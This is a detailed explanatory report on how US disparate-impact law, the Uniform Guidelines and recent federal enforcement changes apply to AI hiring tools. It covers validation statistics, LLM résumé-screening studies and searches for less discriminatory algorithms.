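To show construct validity, an employer needs data showing that the procedure measures an identifiable characteristic that matters for success in the job. If the bank's software is meant to measure patience, the bank has to show that it does and that patient people handle calls better. This usually requires a criterion-related study as well, and the agencies warned that the whole effort would be "extensive and arduous".

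Content validity is often the easiest to show, because it requires no data on how anyone performed. However, under section 1607.14(C), an employer cannot rely mainly on it for a procedure said to measure traits such as intelligence, personality, judgement or leadership. Employers also cannot use it for skills that new employees will learn on the job. An employer can therefore use it to defend a coding exercise for programmers, but not software that infers leadership from an applicant's choice of words.

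### Running a criterion-related study

The bank would begin with a job analysis, a study of what call-centre staff do and which of their tasks matter most. It could skip the full analysis if it used a measure whose importance it could show directly, such as error rate, absenteeism or length of service.

Next the bank needs a measure of job performance. Employers often use supervisors' ratings, and after *Albemarle* the bank should tell its supervisors exactly what to rate and not show them the interview scores. Language models may soon do some of this rating. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with human raters on 744 pieces of work, using a consensus of outside experts as the benchmark. Automated ratings would make validation cheaper, but if similar models score both the interview and the work, the two sets of scores may agree only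 because the models give higher scores to the same style of writing.

The bank then chooses a sample. It can test its current staff, as Albemarle did, which is quick. It can also score applicants and check several months later how those it hired perform. This takes longer, but it lets the bank study the people the tool is meant for. In either design, the sample should resemble the job's normal applicants as closely as feasible, including in race and sex.

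The main result is the correlation, $r$, between scores and performance. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if performance rises in perfect step with the scores. If both follow bell curves (strictly, a joint normal distribution), the share of top-half scorers who are also top-half performers is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Top-half scorers who are top-half performers | People needed to detect it |
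|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 0.10 | 53% | 783 |
| 0.20 | 56% | 194 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 85 |
| 0.40 | 63% | 47 |

The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level, the level the Uniform Guidelines generally use. With a correlation of 0.30, about 60 of every 100 top-half scorers would be above-average performers, instead of the 50 expected by chance. That improvement is valuable to a bank that hires thousands of people. But about 40 of every 100 bottom-half scorers would also have been above average.

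As with selection rates, a very large sample can make a trivial relationship statistically significant. Among 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would pass the test, although a tool with that correlation raises the share of good performers only from 50% to 50.6%. The Uniform Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they warn that a tool with a large adverse impact will be reviewed closely if it relies on a low correlation from a big sample.

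If the bank's software learned its scoring formula from the same employees, the correlation will also look too high, because the formula will have fitted some chance patterns in their data. The bank has to check the formula on people whose data wasn't used to build it. This is called cross-validation, and it matters more for a model with thousands of variables than for a test with one score.

### Correcting for missing people

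The bank can rate only the people it hired. If it hired on the interview scores, the low scorers are missing, and the correlation among the remaining people understates how well the scores would sort all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and a standard correction is:

$$r_c = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Here $u$ is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If the bank hired the top half of scorers, $u$ is about 1.66, and an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.32. If it hired only the top tenth, the same 0.20 becomes 0.44.

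Researchers often make a second correction because supervisors' ratings are imprecise. They divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same people. With a reliability of 0.60, the 0.32 becomes 0.41, so the two corrections together have doubled the original figure without any new data.

The corrections address real problems, but they depend on assumptions that an employer may not be able to check. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued in 2022 that earlier research had over-corrected for range restriction, and they lowered the usual validity estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. The Uniform Guidelines call for employers to report the uncorrected correlation as well.

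### Checking whether scores mean the same for each group

A tool can predict performance overall and still underrate one group. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a procedure is unfair if one group typically scores lower but the difference does not appear in job performance. The bank can test for this by comparing the job performance of employees with the same interview score. If Black employees who scored 60 perform better on average than white employees who scored 60, the score underpredicts Black employees' performance. Psychologists call this differential prediction.

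Evidence on the direction of the error is mixed. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, notes that using a single prediction line for groups that differ tends to overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance, but also cites research on algorithms finding that errors could occur in either direction.

The check requires more data than the main study. An employer needs about 325 people in each group to find that a tool's scores correlate with performance at 0.40 in one group and 0.20 in the other, so the agencies generally excuse small employers. The check also relies on fair performance ratings. If supervisors underrate Black employees as much as the software does, the bank will find no difference in prediction.

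### Borrowing another employer's study

Few employers have 194 people in one job, so many would prefer to rely on someone else's study. Section 1607.7 permits this under three conditions. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid. Job analyses must show that people in the studied job and the borrowing employer's job perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study must also have examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market. An employer that cannot run its own fairness study may temporarily use a study that lacks this evidence. The employer may not rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly.

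Under Section 1607.9, a vendor's reputation cannot substitute for evidence that a tool is valid. An employer may not rely on promotional literature, a product's name, the number of companies that use it, or the credentials and testimonials of its sellers or users. The employer remains responsible for compliance, so before buying a tool, it should make sure that the evidence exists and that the vendor will provide it.

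The job-similarity condition may be stricter than the science justifies. From 1977, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that small samples caused much of the variation in results between studies of the same test, as they may have done at Albemarle. They concluded that evidence of a test's validity for one job carries over to others more readily than the EEOC assumed. Their argument is strongest for a fixed test of a well-studied ability, and an AI product that each customer configures differently may not be a single test.

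Current professional advice is stricter than section 1607.7. The CHRO Association, a group of chief human resources officers, produced *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors* with the foundation of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for the psychologists who do this work. The guide, released in May 2026, tells employers to require a validity study in their own organisation and not to rely solely on evidence from elsewhere. It also warns that content validity alone is probably not enough for an AI tool.

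### Applying the rules to AI tools

A model trained on past hiring decisions predicts whom the recruiters would have chosen, not who would do the job well, so Campion cautions that the past decisions must themselves have been valid. He reports that models can match human ratings of applications about as closely as two humans match each other, a correlation of about 0.60. Suppose the recruiters' ratings correlate with performance at 0.20, and the model picks up nothing relevant that the recruiters missed. The model's correlation with performance would be only 0.12, and an employer would need more than 500 people to detect it. The employer can still compare the model's scores with the performance of people it hired. If the scores predict performance, the tool has criterion-related validity, whatever data it was trained on.

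The job-similarity condition is a problem for résumé matchers. One product may rank nurses, welders and accountants, and a study of accountants would give a court little evidence about how well it ranks welders. A vendor could run a separate study for each family of similar jobs, but it would need performance records from its customers. An employer might argue for content validity instead, since a nursing job requires nursing experience. That could work for a specific requirement, such as two years in intensive care, if the earlier work closely resembles the new job. Preferring a match score of 83 to one of 79 is much harder to justify. The employer would need a job analysis, which a job posting does not provide, and would have to show that a higher score is likely to mean better performance.

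An employer that uses a general-purpose language model writes part of the test. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rate sales applicants from 1 to 10 has created a selection procedure that nobody has studied. The scores may change if she rewords the prompt, or even if she runs the same prompt again. The CHRO Association guide explains that language models can give slightly different output for the same input. The Uniform Guidelines call for standardized scoring. Random variation also limits how well any score can predict job performance. If two runs on the same résumés correlate at 0.50, neither can correlate with performance above 0.71, the square root of 0.50. Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation. Fixing the prompt and the model version would at least give the employer a stable procedure to validate.

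Vendors also update their models after a study ends. Section 1607.5(K) sets no expiry date for a study. It mentions changes in the job and the labour market but not changes in the test, since a printed test did not change after a study. An updated model is more like a second form of the same test. The two forms of the Wonderlic were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four of Albemarle's job groups only one of them correlated significantly with the rankings.

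Close agreement between the scores of an old and a new version doesn't guarantee that both predict performance equally well. If the old version's scores correlated with performance at 0.30, and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95, the new version's correlation with performance could mathematically be anywhere from about zero to 0.58. Such extremes are unlikely, but an employer that kept the applications from the original study can check by scoring them with the new version and comparing the results with the performance data it already has.

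A large employer can keep a system valid for years. *Introducing and Maintaining Machine Learning Selection Systems*, by the psychologists Campion and Campion, describes a system that one organisation updated and used for more than ten years. The system processed 77,000 candidates in 30 hiring waves and led to 3,000 hires.

### Published evidence on AI assessments

In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns*, Tippins (2021) called for industrial psychologists to extend their testing standards to AI tools. In January 2023, SIOP took the position that AI assessments used for hiring and promotion should meet the same standards as traditional tests, according to its *Recent Statements*.

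The newest research tests language models on résumés, but it uses "validity" in a narrower sense than the Uniform Guidelines. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested how well models ranked résumés whose order of competence was already known, and whether decisions changed when résumés were reworded but described the same competence. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a validity score of 0.781, and Mistral-7B scored 0.644. Two keyword-matching methods were less accurate than either model, but they reversed only 4% to 5% of their decisions after rewording. A screener can therefore be stable but poor at identifying the stronger candidate. Both language models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models now on sale would perform.

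Castleman and Shen, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), used models to write résumés that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. The models they tested did not always choose the more qualified candidate and did worst when the résumés were similar, a situation the researchers suspect is common in real hiring. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose. Validity also depended on which AI had written the résumé, which matters because many applicants now write with such models. In the largest gap, GPT-4o-mini's score was 16% lower on résumés written by Claude than on ones written by Gemini. None of the résumés belonged to a real employee, so the study cannot show whether a high-ranked applicant would do the job well.

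The dissertation *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches* is closer to the usual methods of personnel psychology. It compared competency scores from a language model with scores from purpose-built models trained on 636 employees recruited online. In a second sample, of 103 employees taking part-time MBA classes in China, the language model's scores did better on several measures of validity. This is promising for general models, but a study of 103 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.27 or more.

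The evidence for purpose-built models is stronger. Campion reviewed nearly 20 studies published since 2016, mostly in leading journals. Where researchers had compared scores with job performance, the correlations were about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after, similar to those for tests of mental ability. For example, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) found that scores from software meant to work across jobs and organisations predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Koenig and colleagues, 2023) covers models that score written and spoken answers to assessments. In one of its studies, a single model predicted both the performance and the turnover of warehouse workers.

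Campion concluded that there is enough evidence to support using machine learning in hiring. That is reasonable for models that researchers have trained and checked for a defined purpose, but many products on the market don't fit that description. Campion found almost no independent research on how well software matches candidates to jobs, although many vendors sell such software. No one had shown that personality scores inferred from applicants' language predict job performance. He advised against letting laypeople use language models to score applicants until there is more research.

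Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people with a stake in the tools. HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, employed Liff and several of his co-authors. Campion has built such systems and was a primary author of the 2026 guide. Their results may still be right, but a vendor has little reason to publish a study in which its product failed. The guide warns buyers about cherry-picked results. According to ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026), vendors often call their tools "predictive" without publishing evidence for particular roles.

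### Is validation worth the cost?

Employers have complained about the cost of validation since *Albemarle*. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result in that case, warned in a separate opinion that applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly could push employers toward quotas, because validation studies would be impossibly expensive and complex.

The complaint is fair for small employers. A company that hires ten call-centre workers a year would need 19 years to reach 194 hires, and by then the job and the software would have changed. Range restriction makes the wait longer. In the bank's case, it would take about 75 people to detect the correlation of 0.32 among all applicants, but the correlation shrinks to 0.20 among those hired, which takes 194 people to detect. Under the Uniform Guidelines, if a study is not technically feasible, the employer should change the tool to remove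 the adverse impact or justify its use in some other lawful way.

A company that has hired thousands of people with a scored interview has a much weaker excuse. It probably already has the scores and personnel records, so it would mainly need careful performance ratings and someone qualified to analyze them.

The benefits are harder to estimate. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), a policy brief against rescinding the guidelines, claims that well-designed and validated selection can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. It cites the 2022 paper by Sackett and his colleagues, but that paper estimates how well different methods predict performance. Converting those correlations into productivity gains requires further assumptions about the job and the applicants. SIOP's members also earn money from validation work.

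The case for validation does not depend on that figure, though. A tool that chooses at random can pass every check for adverse impact, and only validation would expose it. The federal government still wants some evidence of this kind in its own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules in July 2026, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures.

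Each employer would pay less if employers shared the cost. Section 1607.8 has encouraged joint studies since 1978, and a vendor with hundreds of customers is well placed to organise one. Each customer would have to contribute performance data, show that its jobs involve the same work, and use the version of the tool tested in the study.

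## Searching for an alternative that excludes fewer people

An employer that proves its tool is job related can still lose at the third step of a disparate-impact case if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Claimants have rarely won this way, partly because an outsider had to find a better test and prove that it worked. Software makes the search much easier for whoever holds the data. A developer can train a hundred versions of a small model in an afternoon and keep one that excludes fewer people.

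### The third step and the law on cost

Title VII defines the alternative only by reference to earlier law. Under subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, a claimant's demonstration of an alternative must follow "the law as it existed on June 4, 1989". The Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove* the next day, and Congress wanted to undo that ruling without writing a definition. Courts therefore must determine what counted as an alternative at that time, and the older authorities disagree.

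*Albemarle* is the most favorable to claimants. The Court wrote that they could point to other tests that "would also serve the employer's legitimate interest" without a similar racial effect. The remark wasn't necessary to decide the case, and the Court did not explain how well the other test had to perform. Section 1607.3(B) of the EEOC's text of the Uniform Guidelines is more specific, providing that if two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

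*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) is stricter. Four justices wrote that an alternative should be equally effective, with its cost and other burdens taken into account. A majority then adopted this test in *Wards Cove*. The date in the statute rules out *Wards Cove* but not *Watson*, although a four-justice opinion does not bind later courts. The Office of Legal Counsel cites both cases to argue that an alternative must work just as well as the original.

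None of these authorities specifies how much an employer must spend. Housing law, which has a similar third step, is no clearer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two statements by the federal housing department. In 2020 the department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it wrote that some increase in cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

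A claimant also needs evidence that the alternative is valid for the same job and has less impact, although the employer has probably never used it. The police officers in *Lopez* failed at this step. In lending, courts rarely reach the third step and regulators' cases usually settle first, according to *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024). With software, the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), and a rejected applicant has neither.

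### Why equally accurate models can differ

Suppose five men and five women apply for a job, and three men and three women would do it well. A model that is 80% accurate gets two of the ten wrong. If it wrongly advances one man and wrongly rejects one woman, it advances four men and two women, for an impact ratio of 0.50. If both mistakes concern men, one wrongly rejected and one wrongly advanced, it advances three men and three women, and the ratio is 1.0.

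Many models can be equally accurate at the same task, a situation computer scientists call model multiplicity. It is common because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values, which records go into the training data and which features the developer includes. Two runs of the same program can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

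In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less impact almost always exists. They point out that each early choice in development leaves many possible models unexplored. A developer who checks only accuracy is unlikely to find the better model by luck. They cite a study of a criminal risk tool in which researchers found alternatives that reduced the racial gap in selection rates by over 10% while staying within 1% of the original's accuracy.

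The argument only works if the original model makes mistakes, since a perfect model has no errors to redistribute. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates where that limit begins. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and 250 in the first group and 200 in the second would do the job well. A perfect model advances only those 450, which is 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. The least harmful way to close the gap is to also advance 50 unsuitable people from the second group, or about 9% of the 550 unsuitable applicants.

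Laufer and his co-authors score a model by the share of suitable people it advances minus a weighted share of the unsuitable people it advances. With equal weights, the perfect model scores 1 and the adjusted one scores 0.91. Any model that scores 0.91 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. Real hiring tools score far below that. For example, a tool with a validity of 0.30 that passes the top half of applicants advances about 60% of the above-average performers and 40% of the rest, for a score of 0.20.

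However, the calculation assumes that someone already knows who would do the job well, so it proves that a better model exists but not that a developer can find it. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a developer with full information could efficiently find one that comes close.

### Running a search

A developer could search by retraining as follows:

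1. Choose a measure of how well the tool works, such as its correlation with job performance, and decide how large a loss is too small to matter.
2. Divide the data into three parts, for training, comparing and a final check.
3. Train many models on the first part, varying the random numbers, the sample or the features.
4. Discard the models that do not work well enough.
5. Measure the gap between groups for each remaining model on the second part of the data, and choose the model with the smallest gap.
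6. Measure the chosen model again on the third part. The smallest of 100 gaps is partly luck, so it will usually look larger on new data.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simpler version that skipped the fourth step. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, then repeatedly drew 100 of them and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. One task was to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000. When they varied the training sample for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the chosen model had a gap about one percentage point smaller than the average model's and was slightly more useful. The gap shrank by 4.5 points for single decision trees and by 1.7 points for logistic regression, though the chosen logistic regression model was less useful than average. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the search produced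 no reliable improvement.

Gillis and colleagues searched more directly, using a program that looks through all linear models (those that add up weighted features) for the one with the smallest gap between groups, while keeping both kinds of error at or near the original model's rates. If it finds no suitable model, the lender has evidence that no linear alternative exists for that data. The program found a less discriminatory model in all 18 audits they ran on three datasets, and the improvement held up on new data in 15 of them. In one audit, the original model's rate of wrongly denying loans was 13.9 percentage points higher for people with thin credit files than for others. The alternative reduced that difference to 3.3 points. Several other original models had gaps of about one point or less, which left little to gain.

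A search can include more than one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that a random forest and a linear model may be about equally accurate but reach their predictions differently.

Sceptics object that a search like this has no natural end. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. If $c$ is the cost of training another model and $b$ is the value of reducing the gap by one unit, the developer may stop once

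$$\text{expected reduction from one more model} \le \frac{c}{b}$$

If another model costs $50 and the employer values each percentage point cut from the gap at $10,000, the employer can stop searching when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by 0.005 points or less. The returns shrink quickly because, after $n$ random tries, the next model has only a 1 in $n+1$ chance of having the smallest measured gap so far. In tests on credit and housing data, the expected gain per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten.

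The developer does not know the true expected gain, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. A developer could show this limit to a court as evidence that further retraining was pointless. But to use the rule, the developer must put a value on reducing the gap, and the law does not supply one. The rule also covers only the training procedure that the developer chose, so retraining a résumé ranker sixty times will not reveal that a short work sample would have been better than any of the resulting models.

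None of these experiments used hiring data, and lenders have two advantages over employers. They eventually learn which borrowers repaid, although not what would have happened to the people they rejected. Many also already check their models for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, describes basic fairness practices at lenders that are largely absent in other fields, which is the clearest contrast it draws between them. An employer without performance records can calculate the impact ratio of each of 100 résumé rankers, but it can't tell which of them still identify good workers.

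Employers that buy their software can still vary how they use it. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should investigate different ways of using a procedure as well as different procedures. An employer could lower the cutoff, reword the prompt it gives a language model, or use scores to pass or fail applicants instead of ranking them. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a pass-fail screen, the employer needs stronger evidence to justify it, because evidence that justifies the screen may not justify ranking by the same scores.

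### Alternatives found in hindsight

A claimant who obtains the employer's data can also search for an alternative, with the advantage of knowing who actually applied. Laufer and colleagues warn that this makes it too easy to find a model that outperforms the employer's on the existing data. A claimant could propose a rule that selects every good worker in the old training data and every person who has applied since. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first dataset and show no gap in selection rates between groups on the second, but be useless for hiring. Real models can overfit in the same way, though less obviously, and by the time of a trial neither side has fresh data to test them on.

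One proposed solution is to ask how accurate and how discriminatory a model could reasonably be expected to be on future applicants. A court would then distrust a complicated neural network that a claimant had fitted to the data to beat an employer's simple formula. Whether the employer acted wrongly would be judged only on the data it had before launching its model. Data collected after launch is more useful for deciding which model the employer should use next.

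A firm that searches in good faith will also sometimes reject the less discriminatory model. In the census test with random forests, the model chosen from 100 had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. The researchers therefore advise against punishing a firm just for considering and rejecting a model that later looks less discriminatory. Without that protection, each of the 99 rejected models could look like the exam Ford developed, an alternative that the employer had but did not use.

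### When the alternative is slightly less valid

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and an employer advances the top half. Model A has a validity of 0.30 and an impact ratio of 0.72 for women. Model B has a validity of 0.29 and a ratio of 0.85. If scores and performance follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 581 | 541 |
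| Women advanced | 419 | 459 |
| Above-average performers among the 1,000 advanced | 597 | 594 |

Model B advances 40 more women and 40 fewer men, and the employer loses about three above-average performers in a thousand. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the two models are probably "substantially equally valid", so the employer should use B. B would also serve the employer's legitimate interest, as *Albemarle* requires.

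B would also pass some of the tests that lenders use. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three recurring ones: the alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the original, falls within the original's margin of error, or still outperforms an earlier version of the lender's system. In a study of 400 employees, the margin of error around 0.30 would run from about 0.21 to 0.39, and B falls well within that range.

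If the alternative must be *equally* effective, the employer can reply that 0.29 is less than 0.30. The claimant could argue that the difference is only noise, but proving it would be very hard. Even a real difference of 0.01 in validity would take about 7,000 employees to have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming both models scored the same employees and their scores had a correlation of 0.95. Ordinary studies therefore cannot show which model is better, so the claimant, who has the burden of proof at the third step, loses.

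The looser standard makes more sense here. A validity difference of 0.01 is one an employer would hardly notice, and validity estimates are too imprecise for it to justify excluding 40 women. The case would be harder if B's validity were 0.25. The employer would then lose about 17 above-average performers in a thousand, and a court would have to decide whether that really harmed the business, which might depend on whether the job was stocking shelves or flying aircraft.

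### Who should have to search

Black and colleagues propose moving part of the burden to the second step. To prove business necessity, an employer would have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using the one it chose. They rely partly on *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), in which a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court later described alternatives as something for the claimant to show, but it did not overrule *Lorillard*. As late as 2006, another appeals court treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's defence.

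The practical argument for having the developer do the search is strong because the developer already has the data and is already comparing models, while a rejected applicant would need to obtain both the data and the computing power. Critics reply that an employer cannot prove that no alternative would exclude fewer people. But the proposal requires only a reasonable, documented effort, and the stopping rule suggests that this may take fairly little work.

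The legal argument is weaker, because the 1991 Act expressly requires "the complaining party" to demonstrate an alternative, and no court had considered a duty to search for better algorithms when the article appeared in 2024. The Uniform Guidelines provide firmer support, since they already call for employers to investigate alternatives as part of any validity study the Guidelines require. An employer that makes a reasonable effort to find alternatives and proves its test is valid may keep using it until the test is due for review.

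### *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores

The law limits how an employer may correct a gap once it finds one. Subsection (l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which test users reported each person's rank within their own racial group. An employer may lower its pass mark from 60 to 55, for example, only if the new mark applies to men as well as women.

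*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a less direct correction. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. City rules limited each promotion to the three highest scorers, so all ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain vacancies. After heated public hearings, the city's civil service board split 2–2, so the results did not take effect and nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

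The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It found disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for fearing disparate-impact liability. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the pass rates alone were not enough, though they clearly failed the four-fifths rule. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

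New Haven's proposed alternatives failed for lack of evidence. One proposal was to count the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40%, which would have made some Black candidates eligible. But the city could not show that the original weighting was arbitrary or that the new one would be equally valid. Another proposal was to group similar scores into bands and treat them as ties. Kennedy wrote that if the city had done this after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher, it would have violated the ban on adjusting scores by race. He wrote that while designing a test, however, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

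### Four uses of group data

An employer that wants to reduce a gap can use data on race or sex in four ways, which carry different legal risks.

| What the employer does | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measures results by group | Calculates an impact ratio for each model | Low |
| Chooses between models | Uses B because its impact ratio is higher | Moderate, and disputed |
| Trains with group data | Penalises a model for gaps while it is learning | Higher, and unsettled |
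| Changes scores by group | Adds five points to every woman's score | Unlawful |

Measuring is the safest because it changes nobody's result, and the Uniform Guidelines call for it. Changing scores by group is the clearest violation. Deliberately scoring women and men differently is also disparate treatment, and business necessity is no defence to that. A vendor would therefore gain very little by arguing that a résumé ranker is not a "test", a word that the U.S. Code leaves undefined in the subsection on changing scores.

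Choosing between models is more contested. Model B applies one rule to everyone and doesn't require data on an applicant's sex. If the employer chooses it before anyone applies, no applicant has a result thrown out, as the firefighters in New Haven did. But the employer still chose B because of its effect on women, and 40 men who would have advanced under Model A do not. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The same reasoning could apply to sex. Title VII also prohibits making race or sex "a motivating factor" in an employment practice.

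Taken literally, that argument would make the third step self-defeating. Congress made employers liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact, so it can hardly have meant to forbid them from adopting one for that reason. Choosing B is easiest to defend if the employer does it early, has evidence that B works about as well as A, and is not aiming for a fixed share of each group. Rescoring people with B after they have passed under A would be much closer to the facts of *Ricci*.

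A developer can train a model with group data in two ways. In the first, the model uses an applicant's race or sex to calculate a score, so two people with identical qualifications can get different scores. This design is very hard to defend. In the second, the developer uses group data only to guide the training, and the finished model doesn't use it as an input. The search by Gillis and her co-authors works this way if the developer leaves group membership out of the model's features.

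Supporters of the second design can point out that the finished model gives identical applications identical scores. Opponents can reply that race or sex still helped set the weight of every feature, and that a model may learn to reward harmless details, such as a hobby, mainly because they are more common in one group. Black and colleagues describe the law as unresolved and prefer searches that use group data only to test finished models, which they think should not count as disparate treatment.

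That distinction is useful to a cautious employer, but it becomes less convincing as the search grows. Choosing the model with the smallest gap from 10,000 candidates also uses group data to shape the result, though less efficiently than training with that data. The stopping rule also reduces this problem, because an employer that stops after about 60 models has less opportunity to select for chance differences between groups.

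## The constitutional objection and the halt in federal enforcement

For decades, the EEOC encouraged employers to choose hiring tools partly for their impact ratios. The federal government now argues that such a choice can be racial discrimination, and that a law pushing employers to make it violates the Constitution. Since April 2025, the government has stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability under Title VII and begun withdrawing the guidance based on it. It has not changed Title VII itself, which only Congress can amend.

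### From the executive order to the end of workforce reports

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give such claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

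In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close its pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. A worker must file a charge, or complaint, with the agency before suing under Title VII. She can still sue after the agency closes it, but she loses the chance that federal investigators will obtain the employer's data for her.

On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. That was legally easier than challenging disparate impact in employment, because Congress never wrote the doctrine into Title VI.

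Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. In an opinion dated 9 June, OLC concluded that they were not. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. In July OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules. In late October the EEOC revoked its guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. OLC had criticised similar advice on background checks in its opinion.

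The EEOC is withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines more slowly. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a two-part process. The agency planned to rescind the rules on adverse impact and validation through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though the dates in such agendas often slip. In October it sent the rescission to the White House for review, Law360 reported. The guidelines remain in effect until a final rule rescinding them takes effect. The record-keeping provisions need a separate rule, which the July agenda listed only as a proposal. Two weeks after the OLC opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of those records without changes, according to DirectEmployers.

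The EEOC also said that its rescission does not affect how other agencies interpret the Uniform Guidelines. Four agencies adopted them, so the EEOC cannot withdraw them for the others.

Ending the workforce reports took less time. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by job category. According to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026), the duty also covered federal contractors with 50 or more employees. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the reports. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

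The agency had estimated that the reports cost employers roughly $273 million a year. Lucas told the commission that the reports at least raised serious constitutional concerns. She has also argued that investigators can still subpoena the data. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that ending the reports would make discrimination harder to prove.

These reports could not have revealed a résumé ranker's impact ratio, because they counted employees, not rejected applicants. But investigators used them to decide which companies to examine. An agency that must suspect an employer before it can subpoena the numbers will have more trouble finding one whose software nobody has complained about.

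### The argument that outcomes pressure employers

The Office of Legal Counsel reaches its conclusion through three premises:

1. Liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions based on race.
2. The government may not push private employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to commit.
3. If one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts and another reading is fairly possible, the government should adopt the other one. Lawyers call this constitutional avoidance.

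Under the opinion's reasoning, Title VII should therefore penalise a neutral practice only when the circumstances strongly suggest that the employer meant to discriminate. Unequal results would be one kind of evidence of intent, but no longer grounds for a separate violation.

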